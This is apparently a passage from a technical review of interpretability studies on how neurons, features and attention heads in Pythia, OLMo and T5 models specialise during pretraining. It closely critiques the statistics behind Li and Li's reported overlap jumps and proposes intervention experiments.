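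Most of the early improvement comes from learning which words are common. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to words with three predictors: the word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. In every model, the influence of word frequency rose first, then declined as longer word sequences gained influence. In Pythia-410M, the three predictors together explained less than half of the variation up to step 32, but at least half at every later checkpoint. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already found that models learn word frequencies before word pairs. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that Pythia's internal representation of word frequency is absent at initialisation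 and forms within a few thousand steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens, or only those of token pairs. The models' predictions improved on both kinds of text until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then got worse for a while as the models began to rely on longer patterns. Loss on the single-token text reached its low point first. The random seed made very little difference.

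Models learn grammar later in training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds of Pythia-410M on pairs of singular and plural sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". Up to step 512, every seed got both sentences right in fewer than 2% of pairs, because the models always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the median seed got both right in 96.9% of pairs. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B in *Crosscoding Through Time*. After 128 million training tokens, the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and after 4 billion it was above 90%.

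These studies tested verbs, and a model might learn determiner–noun agreement earlier because the two words are often adjacent. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that accuracy on determiner–noun agreement rises similarly across seeds and sizes of GPT-2. It does not report Pythia's accuracy at step 80, and Li and Li do not report their model's accuracy on any of the 14 tasks. The jumps they found probably happened while the model was learning word frequencies and word pairs, well before it could reliably apply an agreement rule.

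### The two jumps

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap before the first jump | About 0.14 at step 1 | 0.13 to 0.16 (steps 1 to 17) |
| First jump | +0.080, steps 23 to 25 | +0.067, steps 18 to 19 |
| After the first jump | Fell to 0.19 at steps 34 to 35, then recovered to 0.30 | Varied between 0.24 and 0.44 |
| Second jump | +0.142, steps 74 to 75 | +0.154, steps 79 to 80 |
| After the second jump | Not reported | 0.53 to 0.61 |

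In the second run, the two jumps added about 66 and 151 neurons to the overlap between the 983-neuron sets. Li and Li conclude that the partition "locks in" through two sharp transitions rather than gradually.

The similarity between the runs is some evidence that the jumps are real, but both runs used the same stream of text, so they may not be independent. Li and Li found that a spike in the loss at step 108 had the same shape in both runs and attributed the spike to the data. The jumps happened at different steps in the two runs, so a single unusual batch is less likely to have caused them, provided the batches were the same.

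The overlap also varied between the jumps. In the second run it ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, a wider span than either jump, and the increase at step 23 (+0.074) was larger than the one Li and Li count as the first jump. A noisy, uneven rise would fit these figures about as well as two discrete events. The fall to 0.19 in the first run also shows that the gain from the first jump was not permanent, as Li and Li acknowledge.

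### How unusual is a jump of 0.154?

To judge whether a jump is larger than normal variation, Li and Li calculate how much the overlap changes from one step to the next. If dₜ is the change at step *t*, they estimate its typical size as

σ = 1.4826 × median of |dₜ − median(d)|

For a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes this equal to the standard deviation. Because it uses medians, a few extreme changes have little effect on it.

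The result depends heavily on which steps are included. σ is 0.00754 over steps 1 to 17 alone (the "quiet window") and 0.0249 over the whole run.

| Change in overlap | Size | Divided by 0.00754 | Divided by 0.0249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jump, steps 18 to 19 | +0.067 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Second jump, steps 79 to 80 | +0.154 | 20.4 | 6.2 |
| Recovery from the drop, steps 115 to 116 | +0.149 | 19.8 | 6.0 |

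Li and Li report both figures for the second jump but only the larger figure for the first. The first jump is much smaller when measured against the whole run.

The quiet window is a poor guide to normal variation at step 80. Li and Li chose it because little happened in it, so it is bound to give a low σ. It also covers the steps with the lowest learning rate, when each update changes the weights least. Even if the variation had stayed constant, an estimate from 16 changes would have a margin of error of roughly 30%. The whole-run σ is too high, because it includes the rapid change that the test is supposed to detect.

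A value of 6.2σ would still be extremely unlikely if the changes followed a normal distribution, but they clearly do not. The overlap dropped by 0.151 at step 115 and rose by 0.149 one step later, almost exactly reversing the drop. Li and Li have no explanation for this. A change as large as the second jump can therefore happen without any lasting reorganisation. After the second jump, however, the overlap stayed high for at least the next five steps, so how long a change lasts is better evidence of reorganisation than its size in σ.

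The second run has another source of error because Li and Li used one measurement "slot" at even steps and another at odd steps, and did not correct for the resulting two-step cycle. A constant difference between the slots cannot have produced both jumps. The first jump goes from an even step to an odd one and the second from odd to even, so a difference that made one look larger would make the other look smaller. It also cannot explain a lasting rise. But it can distort the size of any single change, and the low value at step 115 was a single reading from the odd-step slot. Comparing step 78 with step 80, and step 17 with step 19, would remove a constant difference because each pair uses the same slot.

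One simple way to measure the noise directly is to split each task's prompts into several random groups and calculate the overlap for each group at the same checkpoint. If the estimates at step 79 differ by 0.1 or more, a rise of 0.154 at the next step is weak evidence of a real change. Li and Li saved a checkpoint at every step, so they could do this without more training.

### Learning rate

The learning rate increased steadily during both runs, which could make later changes larger. Li and Li argue that this does not explain the jumps, because the learning rate grew 3.33-fold between them while jump size grew only 2.36-fold. They also found only a weak correlation between the learning rate and the size of the changes (0.216 over the run).

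This rules out a strict proportion between the learning rate and the jumps, but the learning rate could still help cause them. If the model passes some threshold after its weights have moved far enough, a higher learning rate will bring it there in fewer steps, and the change will look more sudden when plotted against steps. Li and Li did not train the model with a different schedule, and they describe their conclusion about the learning rate as correlational.

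### How much of the rise is specific to grammar?

Li and Li report that at step 85, the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks is 12.7 times the substrate. Throughout training, they divide by the substrate's value at step 1, 0.0422, but the substrate could be much higher later. In their appendix, the Jaccard index between the top neurons for grammar and those for physics rises from 0.060 to 0.178, and the index for the two other pairs of domains also roughly triples. They don't give the training steps for these figures. If the substrate also tripled, the 12.7 would fall to about 4.

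The top neurons for the regular and irregular tasks are also increasingly in the earliest layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. This can explain only part of the rise, because even if all 983 top neurons for each task were in the same layer, chance would give an overlap of only 0.24 (983 ÷ 4,096), less than half the value at step 85. So the two tasks do come to share more top neurons than chance would produce.

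The regular and irregular tasks may come to select the same neurons because of how training changes the output vectors of their nouns. At step 0, the two tasks share their activation differences in layer 0 but have unrelated gradients, because these output vectors are random. As the model learns that "these" precedes plural nouns, training moves the output vectors of plural nouns in a common direction. The direction that favours "boy" over "boys" then becomes more like the one that favours "axis" over "axes".

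The layer-0 counts support this explanation. Li and Li report that these counts grew from 90 to 365 in the second run. They do not say what they counted, but the figures fit the number of neurons shared by the two tasks, since each task's own set had about 400 neurons in layer 0 from the start. If that is what they counted, about 70% of the neurons that joined the shared set between steps 1 and 85 were in layer 0. *Basic facts about language models during training*, by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, notes that in Pythia this layer's MLP works like an extension of the word vectors. Its neurons can therefore help predict which nouns follow "these".

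Word-pair learning would also explain why the adjective task did not join the other two. Its prompts end in a word such as "bad", so a model that has learned only word pairs cannot use the earlier determiner.

Word frequency alone might have a similar effect. If most singular nouns are more common than their plurals, learning frequencies would also move the output vectors of both noun pairs in a shared direction. To separate these explanations, one could repeat the meaningless-answer control at step 80, with one common and one rare word as the answers. If these prompts overlap with the regular task as much as the irregular task does, the rise is not due to number agreement.

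Based on an experiment with inserted tokens, Li and Li reject a related hypothesis, that layer 0 detects determiner–noun pairs. The experiment's design is unclear. It also counted neurons in layer 0 rather than tracking the overlap through training, so it does not rule out word-pair learning as the cause of the rise.

### Which neurons stay in the shared set

In the second run, 2,303 neurons belonged to the shared set of the regular and irregular tasks at some point between steps 1 and 85.

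| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| In the shared set at both step 24 and step 80 | 165 |
| In the set at step 24 but not at step 80 | 240 |
| In the set at step 80 but not at step 24 | 353 |
| Joined or left at least three times | 1,124 |
| Others | 421 |

Li and Li call the 165 neurons a stable core and say that they make up at least 90% of the shared set from step 24 onwards, apart from dips such as 56% at step 35. This is inconsistent with their own counts, which give a shared set of 405 neurons at step 24 (165 + 240) and 518 at step 80 (165 + 353). The core therefore made up 41% of the set at step 24 and 32% at step 80. The 90% may instead be the share of core neurons that were in the shared set at a given step.

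The core is still larger than expected by chance. Two random selections from layer 0 would share about 51 neurons, and selections from several layers would share fewer. But a noisy ranking would also produce a core surrounded by changing members. Neurons with very high scores would stay above the cutoff, while those near it would cross it repeatedly, even if their true importance never changed. Repeating the scoring with different prompts would show how much of the turnover is noise.

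Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found a similar mixture of stability and change in Pythia-160M and 410M. About 50 sparse features had stable histories, while others emerged and disappeared. Because these are features rather than neurons, the result cannot confirm that the 165 neurons are special, but it shows that a small group can stay stable while much else changes.

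Li and Li also give several percentages for how many neurons remain, which measure different things:

- From one step to the next, each of the two tasks kept at least 72.7% of its top neurons in the main analysis. At step 108, in the later part of the run, one calculation gives 49.3% for the irregular task and another gives 57.0%.
- During the first jump, the shared set grew by 71% in the second run and 121% in the first, but kept only 60% and 44% of its old members, respectively.
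- Between 9.5% and 21.8% of a task's top neurons at step 85 of the second run were already in its top set at step 1.
- In the first run, 79% of the final top neurons already had a positive score at step 1. In the second run, the figure was 53% to 64%, depending on the task.

Li and Li base their claim that training amplifies existing tendencies on the last comparison. However, about half of the neurons with a nonzero score in an untrained network should have a positive one. So 53% is close to what we would expect if the starting scores made no difference, while 79% suggests that they did matter in the first run.

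The third comparison is the most relevant to the stronger kind of persistence, in which the same neurons keep serving the same tasks. Random sets would share 1% of their neurons, or perhaps 5% to 10% if both are concentrated in layer 0. The initial ranking therefore seems to have some influence on the later one for the two main tasks. But around four fifths of the top neurons at step 85 were not among the top neurons at step 1, even though step 85 is less than 0.06% of the way through a full training run.

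### Gradient supply

Li and Li also asked whether training favours the neurons in the shared set. For each neuron, they recorded the size of its gradient, which indicates how strongly the training text pushes the neuron's weights to change. A group's gradient supply is the sum of these sizes. The shared set of the regular and irregular tasks received 2.25 times as much as the adjective task's top neurons at the start and 2.73 times as much at the end. They call the adjective task the loser and describe its smaller supply as relative deprivation.

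They compared the ratio with the ratios for random groups of the same size. It was 9.5 to 11.5 standard deviations lower for the adjective neurons than for the random groups throughout. The difference is therefore not a sampling accident, but it has several possible causes other than competition between tasks:

1. The adjective task has no top neurons in layer 0, where the shared set has most of its members. Gradients may simply be larger in that layer. A fair control would choose random neurons from the same layers.
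2. A neuron has to rank highly on two tasks to enter the shared set, but on only one to enter the adjective set. This could select neurons with larger gradients.
3. A sum depends on the number of neurons. The shared set grew from 138 to 527 between steps 1 and 85, while the adjective set stayed at 983. If Li and Li did not adjust for this, the average shared neuron had 16 times the supply of the average adjective neuron at first and only 5 times at the end, so its advantage shrank.

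When gradients were calculated separately for each task, the ratio fell slightly, from 4.37 to 4.19, so whether the advantage grows depends on how it is measured.

The larger gradients did not lead to larger changes in the weights. The sizes of the updates were about equal in the two groups, and so were the sizes of the weights, which changed by less than 1% over the run. This is a normal consequence of the AdamW algorithm. Leaving out some minor terms, AdamW changes each weight by

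−η m / √v

where η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the weight's gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. If every gradient becomes 2.7 times as large, *m* and √v both become 2.7 times as large, and the update stays the same. What matters is how consistently the gradients point in one direction, not how large they are. Calling the adjective neurons deprived is therefore misleading, since their weights moved about as far as the others.

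Li and Li tested two further explanations. One predicted that differences in supply would produce matching differences in squared weight size, but they did not find these. The other was that tasks separate because they interfere with each other. In the first run, the gradients of different tasks began to pull the shared neurons in conflicting directions as the shared set grew, and agreed again after it shrank. This fits the interference explanation, but in the second run agreement dipped much less and never fell significantly below that of random neurons.

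### Overlap and learning

Li and Li propose that overlap rises above its baseline only in domains that the model is learning. To find out which domains these are, they use a first-order loss decomposition. It multiplies each neuron's activation *a* by the gradient *g* of the task's loss with respect to that activation. The paper does not define *a* precisely, but if it is the ordinary activation, a Taylor expansion gives

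g · a ≈ L(a) − L(0)

where L(0) is the loss with the neuron switched off. A neuron with g = −0.2 and a = 0.5 contributes −0.1, which means that switching it off would raise the loss by about 0.1. A negative total therefore suggests that the neurons are helping with the task.

| Tasks | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|
| Language | Fell from −0.29 to −1.77 |
| Physics and social reasoning | Stayed within 0.05 of zero |
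| Adjective task | Near zero at first. After step 92 mostly negative, with a minimum of −0.34 at step 144 |

Li and Li first concluded that the model never learned the adjective task, but withdrew that conclusion after measuring again. Later in training, the task's neurons became concentrated in layers 1 to 3, where attention can supply information about the determiner. We would expect this if the model learned adjacent word pairs first and slightly longer sequences afterwards.

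The decomposition measures learning only indirectly. It describes what the neurons contribute at one moment, and it has the same linear error as attribution patching. The language figures are also hard to reconcile, because the paper describes −1.77 as an average over the language tasks but gives −1.23 as the lowest value for any single task. Accuracy on each task would be easier to interpret.

For the physical tasks, Li and Li report that the loss fell from 5.545 to 5.142 between steps 1 and 85, which they treat as almost no learning. An untrained model should have a loss of about 10.8 on an answer token, so they must be using a different scale, which they do not explain.

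The overlap results for physics match this lack of learning. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was typically 1.02, and it was between 0.8 and 1.25 in 81 of 85 steps. The partition into four domains that Han and colleagues found in large models therefore does not appear in this window. Li and Li observed a growing overlap between two closely related language tasks.

The physical tasks can move away from their initial overlap while the ratio stays near 1, because both parts of the ratio can rise together. The physics ratio also clearly rose above 1 once, briefly reaching 1.65 at steps 19 to 23, when the elasticity and buoyancy tasks overlapped by 0.395 to 0.499. Their overlap was then as high as that of the regular and irregular tasks, and it occurred during or just after the first jump in the regular and irregular tasks. A change that affected the whole network could have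 caused both the jump and the physical overlap, although the physical overlap soon disappeared.

The evidence linking learning to overlap comes from very few cases. In one domain, two tasks overlapped more as their loss contribution became more negative, and two other domains showed neither change. Even if the association holds more widely, it could arise because learning produces the overlap, because shared neurons speed up learning, or because common word pairs affect both.

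### The planned test in a larger model

Li and Li want to test their hypothesis in a model that can learn the physical tasks. They say a physical group is absent in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B but present in Pythia-2.8B, though they describe this evidence from the public checkpoints as secondhand and have yet to confirm it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) omits Pythia-2.8B from its results because of a possible mismatch between the model's checkpoints and the order of its training data. The possible mismatch need not invalidate a map of one checkpoint, but it makes step-by-step comparisons with the other sizes less reliable.

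They plan to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model from scratch, beginning with a run of 50 steps, or 105 million tokens, which they estimate would take 18 to 29 hours. Fifty steps would be enough to look for an early jump and a difference in gradient supply. The run would end before the step where the second jump occurred in the smaller model, and long before a model could plausibly reason about floating objects.

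The physical tasks therefore have to wait for a later stage of longer training. Li and Li fixed three conditions in advance:

1. The loss on the physical tasks falls steadily to less than 90% of its starting value.
2. The overlap measure rises above 1.5 for at least five steps without dropping back to 1.2.
3. The rise in overlap comes after the start of learning.

If the model meets all three conditions, Li and Li will conclude that it has crossed the threshold. Learning without a rise in overlap would count against their hypothesis, because the model would be capable without being modular, and a rise without learning would also be a problem. The 410M model failed the first two conditions because its loss fell only to 93% of the starting value and the rise in physical overlap was too brief.

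Fixing the conditions in advance is useful because the results so far allow many choices of measure and baseline. A positive result would still be only an association between learning and overlap, and the larger model would differ from the smaller one in more than its ability to learn physics. Li and Li do not appear to have published any results from this run. Yao and colleagues have since followed individual neurons through training in ten seeds of Pythia-410M, but they studied a single grammatical task at the public checkpoints, so this cannot confirm or refute the jumps.

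### Interventions that could test the explanations

Li and Li's claims about the learning rate, gradient supply and the link between learning and overlap are all correlational. Some of the experiments needed to test causation would take little compute, because one can restart training from their saved checkpoints shortly before a jump and change one thing at a time. The restart would also need the optimiser's running averages, because without them it could itself disturb the next steps.

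| Possible cause | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular batch of text | Restart at step 78 and replace the next few batches | The second jump disappears or moves |
| The learning rate | Restart at step 60 with a constant or lower rate | The jump comes later or becomes a gradual rise |
| Gradient supply | Reduce the updates to the shared neurons, or increase those to the adjective neurons | The overlap of the regular and irregular tasks stops growing, or the adjective task joins them |
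| Learning determiner–noun pairs | Train on text in which nouns after "this" and "these" are randomly singular or plural | The overlap stays near its level at step 1 |
| Learning word frequencies | Use the same altered text, which keeps the frequencies of words almost unchanged | The overlap still rises |

The gradient-supply experiment has to change a group's updates directly, because AdamW would almost completely cancel a constant multiplier applied to the group's gradients throughout training. Blocking a gradient altogether does work, though. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) is a precedent for controlling which parts of a language model learn from which text. Its method directs the learning of selected kinds of knowledge to separate modules, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

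The experiment with altered text is the most direct test of whether learning causes the overlap. It should include a control that switches the same number of nouns between singular and plural elsewhere in the text, because editing the text could affect training in other ways. Each version would also need several seeds, because the timing of the jumps differs by about five steps between the two existing runs.

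## Following specialisation through the rest of pretraining

Li and Li stopped measuring too early in training to settle claim (c), persistence. Testing persistence requires following the same tasks through the rest of training, when a model learns nearly everything Han and colleagues tested.

### Designing a study of a full run

Log-spaced checkpoints, each at about twice the step number of the one before, would capture more of the change than equally spaced ones. A network changes fastest near the start of training, and equal spacing would put most of the measurements later, when it changes little. From a public Pythia model, a researcher could take the 11 checkpoints from step 0 to step 512, then steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 128,000, and finally step 143,000. Scoring Li and Li's 14 tasks at all 20 checkpoints would take less computation than four training steps.

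The tasks and prompts should stay the same at every checkpoint. Applying Han and colleagues' accuracy rules afresh each time would change the prompts as the model improved, and a rise in overlap might only reflect the new selection. It is safer to choose the pairs once, using the final model.

A performance floor still helps interpret the results. Judging by the accuracies Yao and colleagues report, a typical Pythia-410M run would pass Han and colleagues' 60% floor on subject–verb agreement between steps 512 and 2,000. Before that, a neuron's high score cannot mean that it applies the rule.

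The two kinds of persistence should have separate curves, and a third curve should show what the neurons do. Let S(t) be the set of a task's top *k* neurons at checkpoint *t*, and let T be the final checkpoint.

1. **Which neurons:** the fraction of the final set already present, |S(t) ∩ S(T)| / k, for each task. Replacing T with step 0 shows how much of the initial set remains.
2. **Which tasks share neurons:** the rank correlation between the overlaps of all task pairs at *t* and at T.
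3. **What the neurons do:** the effect of ablating them at each checkpoint, or the inputs to which they respond.

These curves can move independently. In the ten-neuron example, network A's grammar tasks overlapped by the same amount at the start and the end, but the neurons were different. A neuron can also stay in a task's set while its contribution changes. Each existing study measures part of this, mostly using units other than neurons.

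### Word statistics first, then features

Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. They place the boundary around step 1,000, or after about 2.1 billion tokens, because most of the features they tracked only began to form then.

To test for a statistical phase, they compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in a sample of 10 million tokens. The divergence from both quickly fell to low values. The training loss in this period also came close to the lowest value a model can reach from these frequencies alone. Belrose and colleagues' experiments with artificial text also suggest such a phase. All of Li and Li's measurements fall within this phase.

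Ge and colleagues also compared the direction of each feature's output vector across checkpoints. For features that emerged during training, the vectors before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. After that they turned more slowly, and the final direction still resembled the one just after step 1,000. A feature that has not yet formed has an output vector close to zero, and the direction of such a vector means little, so the early change is weak evidence that training discards any earlier structure.

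Better evidence that new features displace old ones comes from a measure of how much room each feature has. If wᵢ is a feature's output vector and ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, its dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including the feature itself. Two features of equal length at right angles have a dimensionality of 1 each. If they point in the same direction, each has ½, because they share one dimension. The total over all features fell at first, then rose around the turning point. In the smaller model it eventually reached about 70% of the dimensions available. Ge and colleagues suggest that training compresses the initial features to make room for new ones.

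Ge and colleagues report that the new features typically remained for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 66% of them. The typical feature must therefore have survived almost to the end of training. The method may make features look more stable than they are, because the crosscoder assigns each feature a single activation for all checkpoints and so cannot show a feature gradually coming to respond to different words.

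Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on repeated sequences or wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 features from the smaller model, a feature's complexity, as rated by a language model, had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which it peaked, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

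Ge and colleagues also scored features for subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", using attribution patching with averaged gradients on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Features for plural nouns contributed first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted the task, and keeping only those features was enough to restore it.

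The task therefore came to depend on different features during training. But Ge and colleagues ranked the features by their average score over all checkpoints, so a feature that mattered only briefly near the start would rank low. Their ranking is better for tracing the origins of the final mechanism than for finding early mechanisms that disappeared.

### Groups of neurons and single neurons

The idea that training settles a coarse division before the details is older. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, trained two language models from scratch, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer resembles T5, but every second layer contains several separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to one of them.

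The study used 576 tests of whether a neuron's activation separates two kinds of sentence. Of these, 529 concern the senses of ambiguous words, 39 factual relations, and 8 general language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A neuron's score on a test depends on how well its highest activation in each sentence separates the two kinds. As with the localisers from neuroscience, a high score does not mean the neuron affects the model's output.

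In Switch Transformer, the experts are ready-made groups of neurons. T5 has no experts, so Zhang and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into 16 groups, using a method that looks for related neurons. In the trained T5, 33.8% of these groups contained significantly more neurons for word senses than expected by chance, compared with 25.2% of random groups of the same size. The figures were 21.4% and 6.1% for facts, and 12.0% and 0.7% for language tasks.

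To see when this organisation settled, Zhang and colleagues ranked the groups by their average score on each test and calculated the correlation between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints. They did the same for single neurons. The correlation for groups reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while single neurons became similarly stable only after about 75%. They conclude that transformers first build a modular structure and then learn what individual neurons do.

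The order is less certain than this conclusion suggests, because a group's average can be stable while its members change. Suppose half of the variation between neurons' scores carries over from one checkpoint to the next and the other half is new and independent for each neuron, so the correlation for single neurons is 0.5. Suppose also that 40% of the lasting variation is common to all neurons in a group. Averaging 100 neurons mostly cancels the independent changes but keeps the common part, so the correlation for groups is about 0.98. Groups would therefore reach a correlation of 0.9 long before single neurons, even if both had formed at the same moment.

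Random groups would not show this advantage. Their members have little in common, so averaging shrinks the lasting and the new variation equally, and the correlation stays near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues included random groups and found they stabilised more slowly than the real ones. This is good evidence that the neurons in a group already shared something lasting early in training, though not that the groups formed before the neurons' individual functions.

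For T5, the analysis applied groups from the last checkpoint to earlier ones, so it could not find early groups that later broke up. This problem does not affect Switch Transformer, whose experts exist from the start. High correlations between neighbouring checkpoints are also compatible with large changes over a whole run. If each correlation is 0.9 and the changes are independent, the correlation after 20 intervals is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would reveal such a drift.

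### Attention heads that change function

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) directly compared units early in training with those at the end. The units were attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention module, rather than neurons. Xu examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, with one training run per model.

The main test was induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Xu gave the models 2,000 strings of random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A then appeared again, so the correct continuation was B. An attention head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the relevant earlier position as to an average position.

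The number of induction heads reached its final level within 6 to 23 billion tokens, or 0.4% to 2% of training, but not all of the heads stayed the same. Xu compared the first set of induction heads with the final set and found Jaccard indices of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. The table gives the numbers of heads that fit these values, the sizes of the final sets and the changes Xu describes.

| Model | First set | Stayed | Dropped out | Joined later | Final set | Jaccard index |
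|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |

The same Jaccard index can therefore result from very different changes. In Pythia, most of the first heads lost their function, whereas in OLMo the only early head kept its function and others gained it, so the index could not exceed 0.33. Fixing the size of top-neuron sets, as Han and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

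Ablation showed that some heads had changed function while remaining part of the mechanism. Removing Pythia's three dropouts when they first became induction heads lowered accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but by the end of training, removing them made no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. All three had become attention sinks, giving most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text.

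One of OLMoE's dropouts developed differently. Its attention to the induction position fell from 156 times the average to about the average, yet removing it at the end of pretraining still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. By then it attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which provides information that induction needs. The 3.1-point drop is large relative to the final accuracy of 4% to 5% on these strings, but such low accuracy also makes the measurement sensitive to chance. Xu therefore compared the drop with the effect of removing several random sets of heads from the same layers.

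A head can also start to change well before it has a recognisable function. Xu calculated each head's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies from prompt to prompt. For Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio was about 2 at the first checkpoint and rose to 27 after 0.5 billion tokens, but the head did not pass the threshold for induction until 6.3 billion. The ratio can't be used to predict which function a head will acquire, since heads with other functions show the same rise.

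Every head that became an attention sink remained one. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. The growth was gradual in Pythia and OLMoE, but in OLMo sinks rose from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens.

No sinks appeared in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, so Xu attributes their absence to the architecture rather than to learning. Pythia had no sinks in any layer at its first checkpoint, after a single training step, and still had none at step 512. The layers differed only once later layers acquired sinks. Even if the architecture determines where sinks can form, a measurement at initialisation could not have found this pattern.

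The limit may also depend partly on the length of training. Pythia's third and fourth layers never acquired a sink in 300 billion tokens, but OLMoE's third layer acquired its first after 2.5 trillion. The evidence for a limit is stronger in the first two layers, which had no sinks in OLMoE even after 5.1 trillion tokens.

### Reuse across examples

Li and Subramani measured how far a model relies on the same components across a task's examples, with a quantity they call Reuse@P. They calculated it in three steps:

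1. For each example *i*, score all the components and keep the top K%. This set is Cᵢ.
2. Keep every component that appears in at least P% of these sets. This is the task's circuit, S.
3. For each example, calculate |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, the fraction of its own set that belongs to the circuit. Reuse@P is the average over all examples.

Here is a small invented case with four examples and three components in each set.

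| Example | Its top components | In the circuit at P = 75% | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B | 2/3 |
| 2 | A, B, D | A, B | 2/3 |
| 3 | A, B, E | A, B | 2/3 |
| 4 | A, C, F | A | 1/3 |

A appears in all four sets and B in three, so the circuit at P = 75% is {A, B} and Reuse@75 is 7/12, or 58%. At P = 50%, C also qualifies and reuse is 75%. At P = 100%, only A remains and reuse is 33%. Reuse depends on both P and K, so figures computed with different thresholds are not comparable.

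They applied the measure to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used EAP-IG to score whole attention heads and MLP blocks, with 500 examples for each of six tasks. Reuse@95 for the top 10% of components was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was between 0% and 26%.

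These percentages are based on few components. The model has 272 components, so each example's set contains 27, and one component in the circuit adds about 3.6 percentage points to the reuse figure. The early circuits therefore had about 12 to 19 components, and the later ones had 0 to 7. A component also counts almost fully if it appears in 96% of the examples but not at all if it appears in 94%, so a large fall in Reuse@95 could come from many small changes near the 95% threshold.

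High reuse early in training does not mean that the model already had a working circuit for each task, because its accuracy on four of the six tasks stayed near chance for most of the main stage. The recurring components might have been blocks that affect the output on any prompt, like those that different tasks' circuits share in finished models. Comparing the tasks' circuits at the early OLMo checkpoints would show whether the same few blocks recurred in every task.

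Recurring units can also reflect the wording of the prompts. Li and Subramani studied how the finished model Gemma-2-2B works out which of two people receives an object. When they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they removed each example's own top features, the correct name became far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

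To test whether a circuit matters for its task, they calculated its necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The random set has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. A performance floor matters because this formula makes necessity unstable when accuracy is very low. Before the final stage of training, OLMo-2-1B got only about 2% of the addition problems right. With 200 test problems, as in the paper's main experiments, that is about four correct answers, so one answer more or less changes the necessity by about 0.25.

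Reuse and necessity changed again in the final stage, which used about 51 billion tokens of selected text and a falling learning rate. Li and Subramani examined two versions of this stage. Accuracy on questions about the colours of objects rose from 38% to as much as 98%, and reuse on this task rose to 30–33%. On the task about people and objects, reuse fell to 7%, and the necessity of the larger circuit, which contains the top 30% of components, fell from 50–70% to 9–13%. Reuse can therefore rise or fall as a model learns a task better. The brief change in training conditions altered these figures about as much as trillions of tokens of ordinary training had.

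### Where the studies agree and conflict

| Study | Units | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Neurons and groups of neurons | Rankings of groups settle by about 15% of training | Rankings of single neurons settle by about 75% |
| Ge and colleagues | Features in one layer | Most features start to form at about 0.7% | Most features last, but their contributions to agreement change |
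| Xu | Attention heads | The number of induction heads settles by 0.4% to 2% | Some heads drop out and others join |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks | Reuse across examples is highest in the first 0.8% | Reuse falls, mostly between 2% and 10% |

Across these results, some organisation appears early, and an ability can outlast the particular units that produce it. This supports the weaker kind of persistence, at least once the ability has formed. The stronger kind fails for several of the induction heads, and Zhang and colleagues' rankings cast doubt on it for many neurons before the last quarter of training.

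The turnover of heads that Xu reports is compatible with the long-lasting features that Ge and colleagues report. A head has a fixed place in the network, whereas the crosscoder identifies a feature by the tokens it responds to. If one head takes over from another and writes the same information to the residual stream, the feature persists.

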